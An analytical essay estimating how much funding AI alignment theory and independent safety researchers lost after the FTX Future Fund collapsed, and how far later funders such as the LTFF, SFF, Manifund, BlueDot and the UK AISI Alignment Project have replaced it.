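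Cutting a stipend from $220,000 to $150,000 would free $70,000, enough for nearly two average grants, but few theorists had stipends that large. Kosoy's full stipend, including the half that MIRI paid, was $100,000 a year, and Leake's was the equivalent of $60,000 a year. A uniform cut would have saved little on people like Leake, who could least afford it.

Industry pay may also be the wrong benchmark for some theorists' stipends, because their alternative is a university post. Using academic salaries instead would make them cheaper to support. But a professor's job also comes with students, prestige and often tenure, which a one-year grant doesn't offer. A theorist who could get a permanent post at the same salary would have little financial reason to choose the grant. The case for lower stipends is stronger for people who already want to work independently and would accept less in return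 for longer support.

In the discussion of EA Funds' announcement, a volunteer organiser proposed another way to save money, which was for the LTFF to tell applicants it liked their project and ask for a version costing a third as much. The organiser would rather have 30% of a budget than nothing. EA Funds replied that it already adjusted budgets, but worried that applicants might feel unable to refuse a bad offer. For someone writing proofs, a third of a year's stipend might fund four months of work, which could be enough to finish one result but not to develop a new agenda.

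The LTFF mostly reduced the number of grants it made rather than their size. Its average payment was about $37,000 from January 2022 to April 2023 and about $38,000 over the next 11 months. These averages show no sign of a general cut, but the mix of projects may have changed, so some individual stipends could still have fallen.

### From the shortage to the LTFF's closure

The appeal worked fairly quickly. By 13 September 2023 the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, enough to spend about $550,000 a month for six months. Linch no longer considered it very short of money for that period, although it could still have used another $450,000 a month. By 21 December donors had given the $1.75 million in eligible donations needed to claim Open Philanthropy's full $3.5 million match. Together, those donations and the match came to $5.25 million.

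The bar nevertheless kept rising until about September. In November the Long-Term Future Fund published another set of fictional grants, this time representing the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money. By spring 2024 the bar had fallen back to roughly its early-2023 level, which was still higher than before FTX collapsed.

The difference in payouts was large, as the figures from Bergal and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues show.

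| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid per month | about $760,000 | about $488,000 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Grants paid per month | about 20 | about 13 |
| Share of all applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

Monthly payments fell by about 36%, and an applicant's chance of success roughly halved. The LTFF accepted 159 of 825 applications in the second period. At the earlier acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 150 more. This is only a rough measure of the funding shortage's effect, because the applications differed between the two periods. But the managers had described those arriving in 2023 as unusually good, so weaker applications are unlikely to explain most of the fall in the acceptance rate.

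During this period, the LTFF began to apply a stricter standard to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal parts produce its behaviour. It did so because other funders and employers had become more interested in the field, and partly to encourage other kinds of technical safety research. The change may have helped theorists slightly, though the LTFF did not reserve any money for theory.

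In December 2024, Zhang argued in the Long-Term Future Fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* that the fund needed at least well over $1 million a year to do its job. In 2023 it had sought about that much every month, but that was a target rather than a minimum, so the two figures do not show a twelvefold fall in spending. By Zhang's estimate, $1 million would pay for about ten person-years at typical stipends. If the LTFF divided it evenly between training and established researchers, it could support only two to five full-time independent researchers across every kind of AI safety work.

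Zhang also expected the LTFF to fund fewer people at the very start of their careers, because training programmes were supporting more of them. The LTFF would concentrate on people who had finished a programme or were changing fields in mid-career. More than two-thirds of the participants in a typical MATS group applied to the LTFF. Newcomers to alignment theory therefore had a greater need to get into a training programme first.

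The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) returned to fixed grant rounds in early 2025, partly to reset its standard for funding. It thought there were now many more excellent projects to support, while money for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible. Applicants had until 15 February to apply and were due to hear by the end of March. Urgent requests could still go through a faster process, but had to meet a substantially higher standard. A theorist whose stipend ended between rounds therefore had to apply early or meet that higher standard.

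In 2026 the managers decided to close the LTFF, and it stopped taking applications and donations. It still had about $3.7 million, nearly four times its reserves in July 2023, and the managers did not cite lack of money as a reason for closing. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that other grantmakers had built large AI safety programmes and that the managers had other valuable work to do. About $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and other projects under the managers' supervision, and the remaining $0.9 million was to help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

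Legal work had also become a burden. EA Funds had merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2025, and some of the grants the managers liked best created legal or reputational risks for the centre. These included grants to individuals, the kind of support independent theorists depended on most. The LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds. It paid out about half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024.

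## How much theoretical and independent work lost support because of the collapse?

By early 2024, alignment theory had probably lost between $0.2 million and $4 million that it would have received if FTX had survived and other funders had kept their old standards. That would pay one researcher for about 2 to 40 years. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear whether Cornell University received its $1.5 million. Independent researchers across AI safety probably lost more than theorists did, because the Future Fund had been making small AI grants about as often as the LTFF.

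The estimate covers money that the Future Fund promised but never paid and that no other funder replaced, and applications that the LTFF rejected after it raised its funding threshold. Grants that the Future Fund might have made in 2023 and later need to be considered separately, because they depended on a fortune that turned out not to exist.

### Broken promises

Let *C* be the money the fund committed to theory, *u* the share that grantees either never received or later returned, and *n* the share of that money that no other funder replaced. The loss is *L* = *C* × *u* × *n*.

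| | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Committed (*C*) | $1.8 million (evidence: the known theory grants) | $4 million (part assumption: allows for unpublished grants) |
| Unpaid or given back (*u*) | 17% (assumption: Cornell kept everything and the others received nothing) | 90% (assumption: Cornell received nothing and the others about half) |
| Not replaced (*n*) | 35% (evidence from one case, ALTER) | 77% (evidence from one case, Cornell) |
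| Loss (*L*) | about $0.1 million | about $2.8 million |

In the low case, $1.8 million × 0.17 × 0.35 comes to about $107,000. In the high case, $4 million × 0.9 × 0.77 comes to about $2.8 million.

Both replacement rates are uncertain. Each assumes that the whole original grant was lost, and neither ALTER's later grant nor Open Philanthropy's award to Cornell came with a statement that it replaced FTX money.

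The payment rate matters more, and for theory it depends almost entirely on Cornell, which accounts for 83% of the known theory money. If Cornell received its grant and kept it, the loss from broken promises was probably a few hundred thousand dollars at most. If the money never arrived, Levine's group alone was about $1.16 million short. The total is therefore more likely near one of these values than halfway between them.

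The calculation leaves out the $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) because ARC had other supporters who were happy to fill the gap. A broader estimate would include every grant that might have paid for some theory. The highest earlier estimate of those grants is about $9 million, or $7.75 million without ARC. The high-case rates would put the loss at about $5.4 million, but much of this money would have gone to staff, events and experiments.

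The formula also does not count losses to people who had never applied to the Future Fund. Money that Open Philanthropy gave to former FTX grantees was no longer available for others, so part of the loss moved to them.

### Applications that other funders refused

Open Philanthropy's new bar would have excluded about 45% of its recent longtermist grantmaking, by value. But in the same announcement, it said it expected its total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years, so it would have at least as much money to divide among more applicants. Theoretical work would lose funding from this change only if staff ranked it below the work it was now competing with.

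Readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish its ranked list of past grants, partly so that other donors could fill the gaps. Several organisations offered to have their own rankings published. Others feared that people would mistake a judgement of one grant for one of the whole organisation. Without the list, there is no good way to estimate how much Open Philanthropy funding theoretical work lost, and the total here counts that loss as zero.

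Bergal and colleagues estimated that the LTFF's higher bar excluded 28% of grants. If that is right, and the fund would otherwise have kept paying about $760,000 a month, it turned away about $3.2 million in grants from January 2023 to March 2024. Projects that were clearly theoretical had received about 4% of its money, so their share would be roughly $130,000. Both figures assume that the excluded grants were of average size.

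A higher estimate accounts for the increase in applications in 2023. Funding them at the old bar would have cost about $1.25 million a month. The LTFF could afford about $830,000 a month until April and paid an average of $488,000 a month after that, which leaves a gap of about $10 million over the 15 months. Many of its grant descriptions were too brief to show whether the work was theoretical, so the true theoretical share might be three times as high. An assumed share of 12% puts the loss to theoretical work at about $1.2 million.

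Another grant round from the summer of 2023 suggests that these figures are reasonable. Lightspeed Grants received about 600 applications asking for around $150 million. In the discussion of *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023), one of the round's evaluators reported finding $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the standard of earlier SFF and LTFF rounds. The evaluator expected to have $5 million to $10 million to spend. That left $5 million to $15 million of good projects unfunded across all subjects. If theory's share was between 4% and 12%, then $0.2 million to $1.8 million of theoretical work went unfunded. Many of these applicants had probably applied to the LTFF too, so adding the two figures would count some of them twice.

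One applicant thought the gap was smaller and used a rough statistical model to estimate that Lightspeed had only $2 million to $3 million of high-quality requests, with a range from $25,000 to $25 million. If that were right, the round had enough money. But the evaluator had read the applications, and the model's range was too wide to rule out the larger figure.

### Grants the Future Fund never made

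By one 2023 estimate, the collapse removed several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding for longtermist work. The Future Fund had committed about 1.1% of its money to theory under the strict definition and 2.6% under the broad one. The strict share would have been worth $1.1 million a year if the fund had spent its minimum target of $100 million annually, and the broad share would have been worth about $7.8 million a year if it had spent $300 million.

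These figures are a weak measure of lost research. They measure the loss relative to a hypothetical world in which FTX was honest and just as rich, but much of the expected money was never FTX's to give, because the company had lent out its customers' deposits. Theorists who kept their grants were better off than if FTX had never existed. Expectations had also begun to fall before the bankruptcy. By August 2022, falling share and cryptocurrency prices had cut the total capital committed to effective altruist causes by about half.

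The fund also had not settled how it would spend its money in 2023. In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund planned to continue its regranting trial until October and then review it, and guessed that the programme should continue in some form. It had no plans for another open call in the next few months. Cornell's grant had come from the open call, so the source of most of the known theory money might not have reopened soon.

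More money would also not have produced proportionally more theory, because there were few theorists to fund. John Wentworth, the independent researcher whom the LTFF had supported, made a stronger version of this argument in a debate about government funding. He argued that if funders cannot tell good alignment research from bad, a large increase in funding attracts people whose projects are about alignment in name only. They soon form the majority and set the field's standards. Newcomers then learn from the wrong people, and good researchers have trouble finding one another. He thought alignment was especially vulnerable because it has no good test of progress.

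Another researcher replied that secure posts attract more people to a problem, whoever pays for them. France has unusually many permanent, publicly funded positions in mathematics, and it had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, against 15 for the much larger United States. The comparison is fair for alignment theory, since much of it resembles pure mathematics. However, a third participant pointed out that a correct proof about alignment can still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

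Wentworth was discussing sums as large as $100 billion a year, and thought alignment's existing funders understood the problem better than politicians would. The argument therefore doesn't show that the Future Fund would have wasted another few million dollars, though it is a reason to expect the tenth million to produce less research than the first.

For independent researchers, the number of grants may be a better measure of the loss than the amount of money. Regrantors had made 60 AI grants by mid-June 2022, about three and a half months after the pilot began. About 65% of all regrants were for less than $50,000. If the same was true of the AI grants, regrantors were making roughly 130 small ones a year. A reader of Wentworth's post counted 135 AI safety grants by the LTFF in 2022. On that estimate, independent researchers lost a source of funding that made nearly as many grants as the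 LTFF.

This is probably an overestimate, because the fund's spending slowed after June and regrantors may have started with the people they already had in mind. Most of these grants were also small, averaging about $18,000 across all subjects, so 130 of them would have cost only about $2.4 million a year. That is less than 1% of the several hundred million dollars that people had expected.

### What the money would have paid for

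Typical stipends ran from $60,000 a year (Tamsin Leake) to the equivalent of $150,000 (Thomas Kwa). The table uses $100,000.

| Loss to theory | Money | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| Broken promises | $0.1 million to $2.8 million | 1 to 28 |
| LTFF refusals, January 2023 to March 2024 | $0.1 million to $1.2 million | 1 to 12 |
| Both together | $0.2 million to $4 million | 2 to 40 |
| Possible Future Fund grants, each year from 2023 | $1.1 million to $7.8 million | 11 to 78 |

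If one researcher costs $60,000 a year, the combined loss would be about 4 to 66 researcher-years, and at $150,000 it would be about 2 to 27. University grants also pay for students, travel and administration, so Cornell's grant would have funded less research time than the same amount in personal stipends.

By a very rough count, about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2022. Losing two researcher-years would hardly have been noticeable in a field of that size, but losing 40 would have been serious for theory because only a small minority of those people were theorists.

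### How far was FTX to blame?

One argument for FTX as the main cause is that the Future Fund increased the number of people who needed grants before it collapsed. A reader of Wentworth's post argued that the fund's low bar had started many projects and encouraged even more people to join the field. The fund then broke its promises, and some organisations were afraid to spend what they had received. Other funders covered part of the gap, but when they held their own grant rounds some months later, they had far more applications than they could support. On this account, FTX left the field with a worse shortage than if the Future Fund had never opened.

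The opposing view is that 2022 was an exceptional year and that alignment theory had mostly been funded by other sources. The funding of the best-known theorists fits this view. ARC had other supporters, Kosoy's stipend came from the LTFF and MIRI, and Wentworth relied on the LTFF and a private donor. None of the Future Fund's known grants was a personal stipend for clearly theoretical work. Cornell's grant was very large but new, so losing it would have returned the field roughly to where it had been in 2021.

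A shortage was also likely without FTX. Another reader estimated that total AI safety funding had been roughly level for two years while the number of researchers grew by about 30% a year. With constant funding, two years of that growth would cut the money per researcher by about 41% (1 / 1.3² ≈ 0.59). But FTX may have caused part of the growth, so the two views are hard to separate.

The timing of the funding shortage gives some evidence about the collapse's effect. On 19 July 2023, Wentworth (2023) wrote in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that grantmakers had for years been short of good people and projects rather than money, but that this had reversed "within the past month or two". Wentworth was not a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth, including reports that Lightspeed and the LTFF could not fund everything they liked. If that date is right, the shortage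 began six to eight months after FTX's bankruptcy.

One would expect a delay of this length if grants supported people for a while. Someone who received a one-year stipend in the summer of 2022 did not need to apply again until 2023, and the LTFF could draw on its reserves until they ran low in July 2023. But growth in the number of applicants would produce the same pattern. Two people who commented on Wentworth's post had left Waymo and Amazon in 2023, after both companies had laid off staff. One had moved into interpretability research. The other also felt that the release of GPT-4 in March had made AI safety more urgent. Neither mentioned FTX as a reason for the move.

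The shortage may also have begun well before Wentworth heard about it. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* is a researcher's account of spending about six months deciding between alignment research and earning money to donate. Nobody the researcher consulted in that time called money a major bottleneck, and several people gave the impression that the trouble after FTX was temporary. Low salaries and unfilled jobs suggested otherwise, but the researcher did not connect these signs until Wentworth's post appeared. Others who replied to Wentworth had been noticing the shortage for several months, and the LTFF had raised its bar at the end of 2022. Wentworth's post is therefore better evidence of when the shortage became widely known than of when it began.

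Judging roughly from the LTFF's figures, growth in applications after 2022 accounts for up to 43% of its $10 million gap. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 in early 2023. If they had stayed at 69, funding them at the old bar would have cost about $960,000 a month instead of $1.25 million, and the gap would have been about $4.4 million smaller. The rest of the gap came from weak donations, which FTX's collapse made worse, and from the end of Open Philanthropy's regular grants. If none of the extra applicants came because of FTX, the high estimate for theory's losses at the LTFF falls from $1.2 million to about $0.7 million, and the high estimate for both losses together falls from $4 million to $3.5 million.

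Open Philanthropy staff told one reader of Wentworth's post that their main problem was a shortage of people qualified to evaluate AI safety grants, so lack of money was not the only obstacle. Another reader counted 53 such grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022, averaging about $1.3 million, and 135 from the LTFF, averaging $38,000. A funder with too few evaluators can give out far more money by assessing large organisations than individuals. The second reader suspected it might be easier for a well-known group to get $1 million from Open Philanthropy than for an individual to get $10,000 from the LTFF.

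Theory had also been losing favour for other reasons. *What just happened?*, a retrospective by a former OpenAI researcher, dates the field's partial turn towards more practical, experimental work to around the time of OpenAI's founding, years before the Future Fund existed. Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive sooner weaken the case for theoretical programmes that may need a decade to produce results.

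The collapse of FTX was probably the main cause of the sudden funding shortage in the winter of 2022–23, but only one of several causes by the following summer. It was the sole cause of the broken funding promises. Many of the refusals to fund work would probably have happened anyway, though later, because they had other causes too.

### Researchers who stopped or changed course

Few researchers have said publicly that they gave up alignment theory for lack of money. People who leave a field rarely write about it where others in the field would read it, so the small number of accounts is weak evidence that few left.

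The clearest account of a researcher changing plans comes from the same writer who asked for more transparency. This person had been doing alignment research on a grant and began a new project before securing money for it because the chances of funding looked good, but the new grant fell through. By August 2023, the researcher thought that earning to donate was probably the better choice if the funding shortage continued. Someone who had known the actual odds could have chosen a different project or looked for a job sooner.

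One reader of Wentworth's post tried to join established alignment organisations and to get grants for individual research, but ended up at a company working on AI capabilities. Another decided not to seek funding for at least six months and to treat interpretability research as volunteer work. Neither mentioned FTX, and the second was not a theorist. Korbinian Kettnaker, the Cambridge doctoral student, did blame the loss of FTX's money when he spoke to Howcroft, but his subject may have had little to do with alignment.

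Some people lost support because FTX had damaged trust. Lightcone Infrastructure closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023. In an explanation reproduced in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a staff member called FTX the obvious example of how building up the community could do harm. The staff member thought, without much confidence in the details, that FTX was somewhat unusual in scale but close to typical of the wider community's problems with honesty and with using expected results to justify aggressive plans. Independent researchers could lose a workplace and daily contact with colleagues when an office like this closed, even if their stipends continued.

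The best-documented loss in theory, MIRI's closure of its agent foundations team in 2024, had little to do with FTX. MIRI closed the team as part of a change of strategy, while it still had considerable savings. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the decision, and then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of Demski's research time that year. Demski had been out of work for more than a month and had not secured a grant, but planned to continue.

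Demski mainly studies when an AI system that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe. This is difficult because the system must trust a successor whose behaviour it cannot predict in detail. People face a similar problem when they decide whether to trust an AI system more intelligent than they are, and Demski hoped that mathematical results about self-modifying systems would help with that problem.

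Demski asked readers to pay for this work through Patreon, a website for monthly donations. The highest option was initially $50 a month, so a $100,000 salary would have required about 167 donors at that level, before fees. Readers urged Demski to offer much larger options, and at least one person soon signed up for $500 a month. If the Future Fund's regranting programme had still been running, a regrantor who knew Demski's work could have recommended a year's stipend and had an answer within 72 hours.

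## Have later funders replaced what was lost?

By 2025 other funders had almost certainly replaced the money that alignment theory lost when the Future Fund closed. Small, quick grants to individuals took longer to return. They became common again only in 2026, and most of them pay for a few weeks of work or a career change. Larger sums for theory usually go through an institution.

### How AI safety funding has grown

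In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese estimates AI safety funding by year and funder. He took the figures mainly from the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funds, and counted only work on risks from advanced AI. Where a fund supported several causes, he estimated AI safety's share, which was about two-thirds for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). He also subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF to avoid counting the same money twice.

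The totals leave out many smaller funds, academic grants and individual donations. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which McAleese estimated at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. They count each multi-year grant in full in the year it was awarded, so Open Philanthropy's giving looks more erratic than its grantees' income was.

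McAleese estimated that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, close to the later press count of $30 million. He left out grants after 1 August because he thought the bankruptcy had forced grantees to return many of them. He also warned the $32 million could be too high if the fund had not paid everything it promised.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 funders in 2025 and 2026. The table combines these with McAleese's figures for 2023 and 2024.

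| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $64 million | $409 million | $1 billion |
| SFF | $30 million | $13 million | $35 million | $64 million |
| LTFF and its successor | $4 million | $4 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| Others | Not totalled | $30 million | $121 million | $784 million |
| Total | At least $80 million | $111 million | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

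The field's funding grew much faster than the average of about $13 million a year in McAleese's data. At that average pace, it would have taken about two and a half years, until spring 2025, to make up for the Future Fund's $32 million.

Part of the jump from 2024 to 2025 comes from a change in what the figures cover. McAleese tried to count grants for AI safety alone, while Manifund's figure for Coefficient Giving combines two whole funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly. Coefficient's own count for 2025, $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building, is still more than five times McAleese's figure for 2024.

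The 2024 total is also probably too low. McAleese's $13 million estimate for SFF is based on about $20 million in grants across all causes, but SFF's own chart, as reported by Manifund, shows $41 million that year. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* reports that about 86% of SFF's money went to AI in 2025. If the share was similar in 2024, the total should be roughly $20 million higher.

The figures for 2026 are the least certain. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation for catastrophic risks in general. By November its two funds had listed $287 million in grants for the year, and it had announced at least $240 million more that was not in its database. Some money also appears twice in the 2026 column. For instance, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the LTFF all contributed to the $45 million that Lightcone Commons, a new grant process, was expected to distribute.

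Correcting for these problems could lower the 2026 total by several hundred million dollars, but AI safety as a whole would still be receiving far more than it did when FTX funded part of it.

### How much reaches theory?

A much larger funding total could still leave theorists worse off if funders had lost interest in their work. Yearly surveys called shallow reviews help check this, since they list research agendas along with some of the people working on them and their funders. The third, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), also estimates staff numbers for some agendas. Its estimates are more than 500 full-time workers for adjusting the outputs of existing models, which most of the industry pays for, and 10 to 50 for removing dangerous knowledge from models.

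The reviews do not show how much money each agenda receives. The reviewers' *Methodology* page states that they do not collate public funding figures. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) aimed to show funders how much each area received, but this proved hard. The reviews also mostly capture work that is ready to be written up as a paper, so they are likely to miss early-stage theory. One reader commented on the 2025 review that the three outputs listed for their own work had invented titles, apparently generated by a language model (Arb Research had used such models to process links). This is a reason to check an entry before relying on it, though one bad entry does not discredit the survey.

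Manifund's database of grants, Trace, had more than 4,500 grants at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*. AI assigned most of the labels for cause areas, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. Even correct labels would not distinguish theoretical from experimental research within AI safety.

If funders gave a total of *T* in a year, and theoretical alignment research needs *A* to be as well funded as before, its share of the total must be at least *A* / *T*.

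| Amount to replace | Share of 2024 total | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million (the Future Fund's clearly theoretical grants) | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| $4.2 million (the same, with mixed grants) | 3.8% | 0.7% |
| $7.8 million (a generous guess at what the fund might have given each year) | 7.0% | 1.4% |

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave at least 4% of its money in 2022 and early 2023 to clearly theoretical work. If other funders had given theory the same share in 2024, it would have received about $4.4 million.

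Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants make it doubtful that later funders have replaced the lost funding for theory. According to a LessWrong analysis summarised by the Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave $28 million to technical AI safety that year, 68% of it for evaluations, which test what models can do or how they behave. That left about $9 million for every other technical approach, including theory, down about 80% from 2022. Theory may therefore have received less in 2024 than it would have if the Future Fund had survived.

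In 2025, theory needed such a small share of total funding to match the Future Fund's $1.8 million that it would have fallen short only if funders had almost entirely avoided it. The field had also grown by around 20% a year, according to the *Methodology* page. After three years of such growth there would be about 1.7 times as many researchers, so matching the Future Fund's total on a per-researcher basis would take about $3.1 million, which is still only 0.5% of the 2025 total.

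### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project may have given theory more than the Future Fund did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, launched the programme in July 2025 with just over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropic funders. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants in early 2026, and another £12 million that brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

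AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. The 60 winners came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. About 7% of applications succeeded, compared with 4% in the Future Fund's open call. Among shortlisted applications, well over half succeeded.

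The programme was unusually open to theory. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the research areas from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, and economic and game theory. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, is relevant to alignment because people will need to check the work of AI systems that can do far more computation than they can. UK AISI said it deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

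Descriptions of five of the 60 projects give some idea of the mixture:

- Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. One part of the project models how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and another asks what a system should remember or forget.
- Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford is developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, as Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes.
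- John Duchi, also at Stanford, leads a project on what data an AI system needs if it is to reflect people's honest preferences.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, again at Stanford, are working on a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. This should make the result of training easier to predict, and they will test it at a meaningful scale.
- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

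The first two are clearly theoretical, the next two probably combine theory with experiment or data, and LawZero's is mainly engineering. AISI and a university picked these five projects for publicity, and five are too few to estimate what share of the 60 is theoretical. But the programme would not need many theoretical projects to match the Future Fund's spending on theory. The average grant was about £450,000, or $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution. Three grants of that size would equal the $1.8 million the Future Fund gave to clearly theoretical work, and seven would equal the $4.2 million that includes mixed grants.

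The eligibility rules may explain why none of the five projects belongs to a person working alone. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a host organisation throughout the grant. Doctoral students could take part, but could lead only if their university employed them. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI expected to pair most of those who succeeded with an organisation that would receive and manage the money.

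This is much better than excluding them, but it gives the host a lot of power. The host signs the funding agreement and bears the risk if a collaborator fails to deliver. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on agreed milestones. A university can pay a salary while it waits, but someone living on the grant would have to cover the first month or more from savings unless the host advanced the money. If a researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends.

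Other conditions did not fully suit theoretical work. AISI had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, but it required "actionability" of every proposal, meaning clear and tangible outputs relevant to real needs. It recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, and a mathematician can promise a paper in that time but not a particular theorem. AISI welcomed people new to alignment and judged their credentials case by case, but it warned that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the relevant field. That would have counted against many of the newcomers whom regrantors supported in 2022.

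The programme has not become a regular source of funding. When it announced the first grants, AISI promised another round for the summer of 2026. It later wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to run other academic grant programmes. Theorists with one-year grants from the first round may therefore face the same problem as the Future Fund's grantees did when their stipends ended, though they would have more warning and usually an employer.

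### Grants for people without an institution

Lightspeed Grants was the first sizeable attempt to bring back fast, flexible grants, in 2023, but applicants asked for about 30 times the $5 million it aimed to give away. Manifund has run a regranting programme since the same year, and newer schemes have followed. The table compares some of these with the Future Fund's programme.

| Scheme | Who decides | Size | Speed | Open to individuals? |
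|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund regranting, 2022 | Over 100 regrantors, subject to staff approval | Mostly under $50,000 | Typically 72 hours after a recommendation | Yes, if a regrantor found them |
| Manifund regranting | 13 regrantors in 2025 | About $14,000 on average | Often days | Yes, through a public proposal |
| SFF Speculation Grants | About 40 people with budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 | Varies | Faster than SFF's main rounds | At least one independent theorist has had one |
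| BlueDot Rapid Grants | BlueDot | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Yes |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | BlueDot | Up to $200,000 | 12 days on average | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | A Berlin foundation | Not published | First answer within 21 days | Yes |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Expert reviewers and a board | £50,000 to £1 million | 8 to 10 weeks planned | Usually through a host |

Manifund's regranting programme is the closest copy of the Future Fund's design, but it is much smaller. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows 331 grants worth a total of $5.1 million, while the Future Fund's regrantors had committed about $31 million in a few months, by June 2022. Manifund's programme is more open, because applicants post their proposals publicly and anyone can see who funded them and often why, so a theorist who knows no regrantor can at least find out whom to convince.

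Few of these grants have gone to theory. Between April 2025 and June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth about $2 million. Judging by the titles and short descriptions, the two largest for conceptual or theoretical work were $80,000 for research on acausal interactions and $40,000 for a project called *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. Acausal interactions are cases in which agents that cannot communicate still affect each other's choices by reasoning about what the other will do. Together the two projects received 6% of the money. Including residencies, seminars and fellowships that might support theorists would raise the share to roughly 9%.

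Manifund argues in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that its early grants have already justified the programme. Its main example is Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first funding, $143,000, in August 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund calculates that its original stake has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had budgeted for all its regranting.

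That calculation treats a later grant as a return on an investment. It shows that regrantors found something early that a large funder later valued, as the Future Fund wanted them to. It does not measure how useful the research was, and an independent theorist who never founds an organisation would score close to zero. A $25,000 grant to Joseph Bloom is a better example of what a small stipend can do. Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months, and the money paid for six more. He used it to release a software library for studying the inner workings of models, and now leads work on model transparency at AISI.

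**SFF's Speculation Grants** involve more money, with about 40 people sharing a budget of roughly $20 million, up from $4 million when the scheme began. They can approve grants outside SFF's main timetable, and a Speculation Grant guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round. In past rounds, over 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated had received one. An applicant therefore needs to interest at least one of these 40 people, much as a theorist in 2022 needed a regrantor.

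The main round takes far longer. In 2026, applications closed on 22 April and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. It recommended $63 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range. Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that manages the process, acknowledged delays and confusion. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward.

One of the grants announced that September was for the independent theorist John Wentworth. On 3 October SFF publicly withdrew it, citing public statements by Wentworth that SFF found objectionable and contrary to its values. Wentworth had already received an earlier Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest. SFF can therefore withdraw a recommended grant before it is paid, and a researcher without an employer has little to fall back on when that happens.

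**BlueDot Impact** began as a training organisation and now makes by far the most small grants. By 1 November 2026 it had made 1,181 Rapid Grants worth about $3.5 million and 95 Career Transition Grants worth about $5.7 million, almost all of them that year. In number alone, these more than replace the 119 grants of less than $50,000 that the Future Fund had made by June 2022.

The grants differ in purpose, though. A Rapid Grant averages about $3,000, enough for a trip to a conference or perhaps two weeks of work. A Career Transition Grant averages about $59,000, much closer to a stipend, but it is for people switching to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. It doesn't suit someone like Vanessa Kosoy, who has worked on the same agenda for years. BlueDot also offers seed grants of $20,000 to $200,000, but these are for starting new projects or organisations.

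Before BlueDot's expansion, individual researchers had fewer places to apply even as the field's total funding rose. The LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. By the end of 2025, BlueDot had made just 27 grants, totaling $12,012. That year FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained more than $30 million in commitments, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). This was roughly 26 times the LTFF's total grants for the year.

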